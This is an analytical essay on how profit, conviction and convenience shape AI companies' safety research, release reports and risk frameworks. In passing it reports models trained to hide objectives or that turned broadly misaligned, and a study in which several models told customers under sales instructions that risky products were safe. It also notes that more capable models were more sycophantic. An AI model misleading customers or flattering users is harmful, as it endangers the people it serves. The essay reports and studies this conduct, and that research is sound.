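Tracing responsibility for a harm is especially hard with AI. Bengio and colleagues note that model developers, the firms that build applications, the organisations that deploy them and the users all share responsibility for what a system does, while information about who made which design choice is mostly private. One of their examples is sexual imagery of a real person generated without consent. The victim suffers the harm, although she may never have been a customer of anyone involved. Their argument is economic, and they don't estimate how much less companies spend on preventing such harms.

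The same reasoning weakens critics' claim that profit explains why companies talk about catastrophe so much. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so a disaster costing fifty times its value would hurt its shareholders no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who argues that developers therefore have reason to rush and to underinvest in safety. In the participant's view, they stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy, but nobody could hold them liable if it caused human extinction. If profit alone set priorities, loss of control over AI should be among the most neglected harms, but the leading developers study it.

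This may be because, as the participant also mentions, everyone who works at an AI company is endangered by every other AI company's recklessness. Tobacco executives, by contrast, could protect themselves from their industry's product by not smoking.

Competition lowers the return on all safety research, because testing delays a launch. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they can justify only by releasing better and better models. But she also reports the view that civil or criminal liability will force companies to make safe products. Competition could explain why companies do too little safety research overall, but not why they study one harm rather than another. That choice depends on the terms of the formula that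 differ between harms.

### What sponsors did in food, drugs and tobacco

Health researchers have studied corporate funding for decades, so their evidence is much better than anything available on AI. Alice Fabbri led a scoping review of 36 studies on how sponsorship affects the choice of research topics. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and showed that industry favours products, processes and activities that can be sold. Seven drew on companies' internal documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields by funding topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten relied on researchers' accounts of their experience. According to the University of Sydney (2018), these studies linked industry funding with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses. The researchers disagreed about whether industry should help set research agendas, and those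 who accepted its money tended to be more comfortable with the idea.

The best-known example concerns obesity. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a study by Fabbri and two co-authors, who searched the websites of ten of the largest food and drink companies for projects with university scientists. Only Coca-Cola and Mars gave enough detail, and their 37 projects had led to 204 papers. About 40 per cent of those papers dealt with physical activity and about 10 per cent with highly processed food, which suggests that sponsors preferred to discuss exercise.

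Coca-Cola's projects produced 180 of the papers, and 46 per cent of those were about physical activity. Of the 24 papers from the Mars projects, which the company funded through its centre for research on cocoa and health, 23 were about nutrients and one was about physical activity. Each company paid for research on the subject that suited what it sold. The study had no comparison group of independently funded obesity research, so the 40 per cent shows that many of the company-funded papers dealt with exercise, but not that they did so more often than independent research.

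The same group did compare funders in a later analysis. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, by Fabbri, Chartres and Bero, sorted 121 cohort studies of nutrition and obesity (studies that follow a group of people over time) by topic and funder, and found no statistically significant difference in topics. But few of the papers disclosed money from food companies, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

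Studies of industry funding across universities also disagree. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, note that some found a bias towards private needs and others no significant skew. They suspect both kinds of study examined the wrong thing, because researchers may not notice what influences them and a company's priorities can spread from a university it funds to one it doesn't. They analysed 95,415 articles published in 30 leading biomedical journals between 1999 and 2018, and mapped which institutions most often wrote papers together. Large drug companies such as Roche, Merck and Novartis were among the 200 most connected institutions. The field's most frequent terms leaned towards cancer and heart disease, while terms about the pathogens behind recent epidemics made up about 1 per cent.

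They conclude from this that drug companies help set the agenda for everyone, which goes further than their data support. Joint authorship doesn't show who influenced whom, and cancer and heart disease would be popular research subjects in any rich country. But they do show that universities are a poor control group for the drug industry, because the two work so closely together.

Sponsorship is more clearly associated with results than with topics. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* (Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports food-industry involvement in 196 of 1,461 papers from ten nutrition journals. Of these 196, 55.6 per cent reported findings that favoured the industry, compared with 9.7 per cent of an equally large random sample of the other papers. Akl and Khamis cite a systematic review in which studies sponsored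 by drug and device companies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked. For conclusions in nutrition research, the ratio was 1.31, but the margin of error was just wide enough to include no difference.

A company can produce such numbers without falsifying anything, by choosing which question to study. For example, it can test its drug against a placebo instead of a rival's drug. In one overview, most industry-funded trials compared the drug with either a placebo or another product or dose from the same company.

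*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) shows companies going further than this. It draws on 68 publications about eight industries, including tobacco, fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling, and identifies five broad strategies that all eight used. Companies influence how scientists conduct and publish research, how people interpret it and how far it reaches. They also try to create policymaking conditions that favour their evidence, and to gain trust as scientific authorities. The most relevant tactic here is what the paper calls "safe" research, which draws attention away from a product's harms or presents the product as part of the solution. Companies also prevented "risky" research or did it covertly so they could drop it if the results were bad, and some employed lawyers to manage entire research programmes.

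Legg and colleagues looked for publications about corporate influence, so their catalogue shows that companies in many industries have done these things but doesn't show how often. A company that funded honest research and published it without interference would probably not appear in it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of this evidence concerns companies that pay outside scientists. AI developers mainly employ their own, and the food study excluded such in-house research. An employer has more control than a sponsor because it decides promotions and computing budgets as well as grants, so the effect could be stronger in AI. It could also be easier to excuse, since people don't expect a car company's engineers to work on urban planning.

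Outsiders could investigate sugar or cigarettes without the manufacturer's permission. They often can't do the same with the most capable AI models, because only the developer has the unreleased versions, the training data and the usage records. Suppressing a result is therefore more effective in AI than it was in nutrition.

In another respect, AI companies have less reason to behave like tobacco companies, because much AI safety research improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer, began as a safety technique and helped to make chatbots worth paying for. A cigarette maker gained nothing from learning more about cancer, since it could not make a safe cigarette. AI developers also say in public that their technology might be catastrophic, and it is hard to think of a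 tobacco company that did the same.

Finally, health researchers have a workable baseline in statistics on death and disease, but nobody has comparable figures for AI harms. Critics know roughly how many people poor diets kill, so they can say that sponsors neglect diet.

### Eighty papers and a forecast

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied the incentive argument directly to AI developers. They collected papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They sorted the 80 papers by approach and judged how each approach would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

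| Approach | What it involves | Papers | Benefit to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | Large |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Indirect, possibly significant |
| Robustness | Keeping a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows higher-stakes uses |
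| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Some insight into improving models |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing a model's pursuit of resources or influence | 3 | Possibly negative |
| Honest AI | Making a model report what it believes | 3 | Large |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe on theoretical grounds | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
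| Model organisms | Building misaligned models in order to study them | 1 | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from AI systems that interact | 0 | Growing |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | Little |

The pattern fits the commercial explanation quite well. Of the 80 papers, 72 (90 per cent) belong to the five approaches in which Delaney and colleagues saw a reasonably clear benefit to the product. The other eight belong to approaches with little benefit or a possible cost.

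Honest AI is one exception. It would be very valuable commercially but has only three papers, perhaps because companies keep useful methods to themselves. Multi-agent safety is another, with no papers, though this is partly because the search missed relevant work by DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues also judged the incentives qualitatively, and did so for the same approaches whose papers they were counting, which makes a good fit easier to find. They did not examine misinformation, emotional dependence or labour conditions, so the study concerns how developers choose methods for reducing large-scale harms, not how they choose between those harms and others.

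Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would probably do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, but that their incentives would not shift much towards model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. On model organisms, they reasoned that a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model gains no product from it, may alarm the public, and may give regulators and plaintiffs evidence that such models are possible. They thought Anthropic might be an exception, since it had pioneered the method and might continue even against its incentives.

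Anthropic did continue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. OpenAI is a better test of the forecast, which made no exception for it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models to give bad advice on narrow subjects, found that the models then misbehaved on unrelated ones, and traced the change to patterns inside the models. Outside researchers had reported the basic effect a few months earlier.

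So the forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms, at least for these two companies. A defender of the incentive model could fairly reply that the incentives changed, because if a little bad training data can spoil a model's behaviour everywhere, understanding why is ordinary quality control. But an explanation that its defenders can adjust after each surprise doesn't predict much. The only proper way to check the forecast for multi-agent safety and safety by design would be to repeat the original count for a later period.

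### Research that companies held back

Most evidence about research that companies stopped or kept private comes from employees who talked to journalists. For an April 2025 report on Google DeepMind, the *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that publication was worthwhile, according to passages from the report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

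Most of the research DeepMind reportedly withholds has little to do with harms. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing capability research such as the papers on the transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models depend on. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the company also reportedly held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it did not block papers about security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

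A few months later, British lawmakers accused DeepMind of breaking a public commitment. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model as a "preview" and published a six-page safety document three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers complained that the document gave no substantial detail about outside testing, while a spokesperson defended the company's practices. A late report is weaker evidence than a suppressed one that profit steers safety research, because a team that was behind schedule would also publish late.

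Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* recounts a late 2025 *WIRED* report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings by its own economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

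Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* reports OpenAI's statement that its economists still published rigorous analysis. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. That position is reasonable for a company, but it would make it easier to publish research on harms OpenAI can help address than on those it can't.

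The allegation against Meta concerns social media, not AI models, but it involves a harm close to emotional dependence. In a lawsuit brought by American school districts, court filings made public in November 2025 described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta replied that it had stopped because the method was flawed. The objection isn't frivolous, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and their expectations could have influenced their answers. It would be more persuasive if Meta had then run and published a better study of the same question.

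There are good reasons to withhold some safety research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to publish less on robustness than they do, because explaining how a defence works can help an attacker defeat it. A cautious company would mainly hold back work on pathogens, cyberattacks and ways round its safeguards, while a self-interested one would hold back embarrassing results that would help no attacker. Among the known cases, the employment figures, the poor showing against a rival's model and the study of loneliness all fit self-interest, and only the reported work on flaws in OpenAI's models might fit caution. However, an employee is much more likely to complain to a journalist about a suppressed jobs study than about suppressed instructions for making a virus, so most known cases would look self-interested even if most withholding were cautious.

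### Money, conviction or convenience

University researchers don't sell chatbots, yet the share of their papers that deals with medicine, misinformation and the other high-risk areas Strauss and colleagues searched for is only slightly larger than at companies. If profit were the main reason for the low share at companies, the gap should be wide. Universities may have absorbed the priorities of the companies they work with, as Testoni and colleagues argue for medicine. AI researchers at universities rely on companies for models, grants and their students' future jobs. But nobody has traced that influence topic by topic, and without such evidence the similarity counts somewhat against the profit explanation.

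Convenience is a simpler explanation for the similarity, since researchers prefer questions they can readily answer, whoever pays them. A researcher can test a model for hallucination in an afternoon by comparing its answers with a list of correct ones. Testing for emotional dependence requires following people for weeks and finding a comparable group who did not use the product.

If ease of measurement decided what gets studied, companies would lead the research on how products in use affect people, because they hold the records of their users' conversations and universities mostly don't. In most areas, companies don't appear to lead it. Privacy rules account for part of this, since a company can't freely experiment on its customers. But they can't account for what *WIRED* reported about OpenAI's economists, who already had the staff, data and findings but reportedly lacked permission to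 publish.

The evidence that sincere conviction shapes safety research is stronger than critics of the industry usually admit. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they left values out of their forecast because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of research. The three companies sell similar products under similar laws, so incentives alone should lead to similar research. Yet Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers in the study's data, well over half, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history might explain this. A company might also focus on interpretability to attract talented staff or cautious customers, but it is hard to see why only one of the three would have found that profitable.

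Researchers' convictions and a company's interest in profit can also work together. A company doesn't need to ask anyone to study a commercially convenient harm if it can hire people who already want to. Some researchers will care about biological weapons and others about loneliness, and the company decides which team grows. Every researcher may be sincere, and the company's overall research may still favor topics that help revenue. Interviews with researchers would not reveal this, for much the same reason that Testoni and colleagues distrust surveys of scientists.

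Profit alone does not easily explain research on loss of control, which brings in little revenue and aims to prevent a catastrophe whose harm would fall largely on people outside the company. Only four of the 80 papers were on power-seeking, model organisms or control, although some interpretability and evaluation work serves the same end. The research also seems to have been vulnerable to commercial pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and that only about 16 remained. He attributed this to people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. These figures are one critic's estimate, and they describe resignations, not budget cuts. Some of the work also continued elsewhere, as Jan Leike,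 who had co-led OpenAI's team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems, moved to Anthropic to carry on with it.

The most plausible explanation is that companies do safety research out of conviction, and that commercial pressure limits how much they do. Few founders started with strong convictions about harms such as emotional dependence and job losses, so research on them has less to offset that pressure. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, and several kinds of data could overturn it.

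One way to test whether profit steers safety research is to track what researchers study as they move between universities and companies. If conviction determines their topics, someone who worked on misinformation at a university should still be working on it two years after joining a developer. If incentives do, that person should change topics after joining and change back after leaving. Publication records already contain most of the necessary data. However, a change of topic would not be conclusive, because some people may move to drop a subject they are tired of.

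Another comparison is between companies with different sources of revenue. A developer that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot, but one that charges businesses per task does not. If profit steers safety research, the developer selling to businesses should do more research on emotional dependence, relative to its size. It should do less if developers mainly study what is convenient, because a company with few ordinary consumers has little data on them.

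A sudden change in liability would also help show whether profit steers research. If courts began to award large damages for one harm but not for another that was equally easy to study, a profit-seeking company would shift its research towards the first, or perhaps stop keeping written records. Sincere researchers would have no reason to change what they studied, unless the trial persuaded them that the harm was real.

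The most direct evidence would be a list of the safety studies a company's employees proposed, with the decision on each and the reason for it. Companies have little incentive to release such a list. Much of Legg and colleagues' evidence on tobacco and chemicals came from internal documents that lawsuits forced companies to release, often decades after the decisions they recorded.

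## Which harms companies test and report when they release a model

Developers usually publish a system card or similar report of their test results when they release a model. A bank choosing between two chatbots rarely runs its own tests for bias or privacy, so it relies on what the developers report. These reports also include routine testing that does not appear in a count of papers.

A harm may be missing from a release report because nobody has a usable test for it, or because the company prefers not to publish what it knows. The lack of a test explains some omissions well, but for other harms, such as a model's energy use, developers once published figures and then stopped.

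### How a harm becomes a score

Most tests in release reports are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. To build one for bad advice about self-harm, researchers define what counts as a harmful answer, collect prompts that might produce one, and have people or another AI model label the answers. They then turn the labels into a number, such as the percentage of prompts the model refused. The developer reports that number, often beside the previous model's.

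Even defining a harm can be difficult. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had recruited mental-health experts to label answers, and the experts needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling before they agreed well enough. Another saw disagreement as information worth keeping, because a stereotype in one country may mean nothing in another. Either way, a harm that people recognise at once takes less work to turn into a test.

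The format of safety benchmarks excludes further harms. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 per cent test only for risks their designers specified in advance. In 79 per cent, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, and 68 per cent use exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Convenience also affects which questions benchmarks include. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks of all kinds, in which 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever examples were easy to obtain.

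Emotional dependence and deskilling are hard to detect with pre-release tests that score replies one at a time. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening for six months and gradually stops seeing his friends. Each reply may be kind and sensible, so the test finds nothing wrong. A developer could simulate long conversations, but it could not follow users of a model it has not yet released.

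Other harms never appear in a model's output. Testers cannot find out what a data labeller earned or how much electricity a training run used by prompting the model. That information is in contracts and meter readings, which safety teams do not normally handle.

Even a harm that suits the format can get a misleading score, because a refusal rate ignores how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

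exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations that contain such a request

Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those about sexual content. In a public collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05 per cent involved requests about self-harm and 5.93 per cent involved requests for sexual content. The paper's formula multiplies how often each kind of request occurs by how often the model complies. By that calculation, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 conversations and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's table gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) These results differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. The calculation leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm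 could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

### What 186 release reports contained

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what developers disclose. It covers the reports that accompanied 186 model releases by more than 50 developers, and 248 sources published after release. Of those later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

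The researchers scored each report on seven dimensions of social impact. A report got 0 for not mentioning the dimension, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. For environmental impact and financial cost, naming the chips or the running time was enough for a 1, because a reader could use that information to make an estimate. When two people independently scored the same item, they gave the same score 85 per cent of the time.

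| Dimension | Release reports with any information | Average score, industry releases | Entries from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 0.51 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 77 (41%) | 0.59 | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 0.70 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 0.76 | 465 |
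| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 0.30 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 (8%) | 0.13 | 0 |

Labour gets the least coverage by a wide margin. Only 15 of the 186 release reports contained anything about the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders contributed nothing on the subject, since they mostly depend on developers for this information.

Across all dimensions, first-party reports (those by a model's own developer) averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside evaluations of each harm, so those studies were included because they covered the harm in question, while a release report got a 0 for every dimension it left out. The paper's tables imply that release reports alone averaged about 0.56 overall, but about 1.7 on the dimensions where they gave any information. Omitted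 dimensions therefore account for a little over half of the gap between release reports and third-party evaluations, and less detailed reporting accounts for the rest.

Company averages ranged from 1.30 for Google to zero for xAI, with Meta at 1.18, OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. These averages don't measure safety work as a whole, because the seven dimensions exclude biological weapons and loss of control, for which some companies have set formal thresholds. Although the study was designed to find what companies overlook, the dimensions also exclude effects that depend on how people use a model, such as loss of trust, growing inequality and emotional dependence.

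### Disclosures that developers stopped making

Environmental reporting fell steeply. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives average scores of 1.71 out of 3 for 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.65 for 2024 and 0.23 for the first three quarters of 2025. Bias reporting fell less steeply, from 0.94 in 2022 to 0.57 in 2025, and recovered somewhat in the last quarter of the data.

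Some of the fall may reflect a change in who was releasing models. The 2022 figures cover only 17 releases, and many developers have entered the market since. Following one developer over time avoids that problem. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but its most recent release in the data mentioned them only vaguely. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, also records that OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power in 2025, after naming Microsoft Azure in 2024.

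Developers also publish some results months after releasing a model. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared between six and eighteen months after those models came out. Such reports tend to be fuller than those published at release, but by then many customers have already chosen a model.

Together, these findings suggest that the best-known developers still consider bias but describe their tests in less detail than they used to. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that discrimination remained a primary concern in company documents for seven prominent series of models. The newer study found nothing on bias in two-thirds of release reports, but it covered more than 50 developers, many of them small.

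### What developers gave as their reasons

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation. The interviews provide rare direct evidence of motive, but the sample is very small.

An employee who worked on model design at a company in the United States said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said the company gave bias reasonable consideration, but that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". An employee who developed evaluations at a company in Canada said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

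If they are right, public concern about a harm can lead companies to disclose less about it. Agenda-setting theories suggest that a company will do more about a harm once people worry about it. But worry also makes an unflattering test result more newsworthy, which gives the company more reason not to publish it. The company could therefore work harder on the problem in private while reporting less about it.

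Sensitive content is just as salient, yet companies report more on it than on anything else in the study. A university interviewee said companies focus on toxicity because they worry about their reputations. Companies may also report more on harms where they can improve the results. A company can train a model to refuse hateful requests and then publish a better score, but that training can't eliminate the electricity bill for a bigger model. If so, salience would make companies more likely to disclose results they expect to be good and less likely to disclose others.

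Commercial secrecy may also explain part of the decline in environmental reporting, since energy figures help rivals work out how much computing power went into a model. But financial cost figures reveal much the same thing, and reporting on them fell by a little under half between 2022 and 2025, while environmental reporting fell by almost nine-tenths. Companies may therefore also be embarrassed by their environmental figures, though the comparison is rough because it includes few models from 2022.

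The interviews have other weaknesses. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and those contacts' acquaintances, and all ten worked in North America or Europe. The interviewers also showed people charts of the reporting trends before asking them to explain the trends, which could prompt someone who didn't know the real reason to offer a plausible one. The remark about business metrics describes the speaker's own employer, so it deserves more weight than the one about the environment, which concerns companies in general.

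A company may have tested for a harm even if its release report gives no results for it. The industry participants whom Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own products. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and companies rarely share such results. One industry participant thought that companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a public-relations campaign. The study had only five interviewees, but it gives a reason to treat release reports as a record of what companies choose to show.

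### Hard to measure or awkward to publish

How easily a harm can be measured explains much of whether companies test for it. A company interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that people know more about how to measure sensitive content than the other dimensions, which are "fairly nebulous". Outsiders have no product to protect, but they also focused on sensitive content, which accounts for just over half of their entries. That share is probably inflated because the search terms for sensitive content included the broad word "harm". Privacy is harder to measure because a tester has to work out whether a model has memorised personal data without knowing everything in its training data. Few developers have ever reported much on it.

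But a lack of methods can't explain why developers stopped reporting something they had already measured. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on environmental cost across its eight releases, so detailed reporting was possible. Free tools that estimate emissions from hardware and running time have been available since at least 2020, including while reporting fell sharply. A developer that rents its computers may struggle to learn where they are, and so how clean their electricity is, but it could still publish the energy used.

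An academic interviewee argued that bias depends so much on context that no adequate evaluations exist. A test of stereotypes in English is indeed little help in judging a model that advises landlords in India. Yet Meta published such tests for three models in a row. The tests' flaws could justify replacing them, but would not justify returning to vague statements.

Reuel and colleagues attribute developers' silence about labour to a lack of reliable methods. That is only partly convincing. The psychological effects of reading violent text all day are hard to measure, but hourly pay, working hours and access to counselling are not, and the paper lists three existing sets of standards for such work. A developer that hires labellers through a contractor could require these disclosures in the contract. A better explanation is that outsiders cannot see labour conditions and customers have little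 interest in them.

### Scores that rise as models improve

A company may also prefer tests on which each new model does better without any special effort. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how many safety benchmarks behave this way. They gave each model a general capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

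Here zᵢ₁ is model i's result on the first test, adjusted so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights w make C capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the 26 chat models in the study, C captured about 71 per cent of that variation. The researchers then ranked the models by C and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models did worse on safety.

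| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, facts supplied | It answers correctly about people from different groups | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, facts missing | It doesn't fill the gap with a stereotype | −37.3% |
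| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

TruthfulQA scores correlated with general capability about as strongly as the mathematics sections of the two main American college-entrance exams correlate with each other (81.5 per cent). A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They give BBQ as an example. They consider the version with facts supplied to be a question-answering test that serves as a contrast to the other version, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

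When a test score correlates highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence of safety work beyond ordinary product development. The harm can still be important, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions. On the sycophancy test, however, the more capable chat models in the study were more inclined to flatter, so a company that reported this test with each release risked publishing a worse score each time.

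Later work complicates the finding, because whether a test tracks capability can depend on the scoring rule as well as the subject. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), run on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. When the researchers scored R-Judge by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16.

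R-Judge's official score has another flaw. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues also found that the same models rank in different orders on different benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of 18 at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising safe records. Its first place may reflect limited ability more than caution, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites another study, which found that results on one safety benchmark barely generalised to another. A developer can therefore pick a benchmark on which its model does well. Some disagreement is natural when tests measure different behaviour, and the samples are small. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in a sample of seven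 models disappeared when Wang and colleagues looked at 18.

### Models told to maximise sales

Safety tests usually involve a user with bad intentions, such as someone asking for help with a weapon. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) examines a harm in which the user is innocent and the pressure comes from the business deploying the model. Petrova and Burden wrote 32 scenarios in health care, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the model was a sales assistant with a list of products, and the more profitable products were riskier for the customer. They ran every scenario with five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral advice to an order to treat revenue as the only measure and leave out any warning that might delay a purchase.

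One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversations from 1 (the model protected the customer) to 10 (it complied fully with harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. Under the most extreme instructions, six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17 to 41 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Grok 4.1, which had the highest rate, told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was perfectly safe.

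Five of the eight models complied more with harmful instructions as the possible consequences for the customer grew worse, and the other three showed no clear relationship. A refusal benchmark would miss this, because a question about whether a supplement is safe gives a model no reason to refuse.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored its own answers as well as those of other models, but its scores correlated strongly with human raters' scores (0.84), and the researchers found almost no bias in its own favour. The conversations were simulated and in English, and newer models have since replaced most of the eight tested. Few real shops would write instructions as blunt as the most extreme ones. However, one of the worst conversations happened under the mildest commercial instructions, when Grok 4.1 helped a health influencer market a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die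 without insulin.

A developer has a commercial reason to avoid this test, because a model passes it by disobeying a paying customer to protect someone else. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a model can still resist the pressure, whether or not its developer trained it to. The difficulty of measuring the harm is a weak reason to leave it out of a release report, since Petrova and Burden have published their scenarios and scripts for anyone to run.

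## How risk frameworks and codes decide which harms count

In a frontier safety framework, a company names a few of the worst dangers its models could pose, sets a threshold for each, and commits to a response when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A release report describes what a company chose to test, while a framework commits the company in advance to testing for certain harms, and sometimes to holding a model back if the results are bad enough. Harms outside the framework carry no such commitment, however much the company works on them elsewhere.

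### What a listed harm gets

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how listing a harm affects a model's release. Before launching a major model, OpenAI runs automated tests to check whether it may have reached a threshold in one of the framework's "tracked categories". Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which can request a deeper study, such as laboratory work by outsiders. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The panel makes recommendations, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

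For biological and chemical risks, a model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic relevant training make a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

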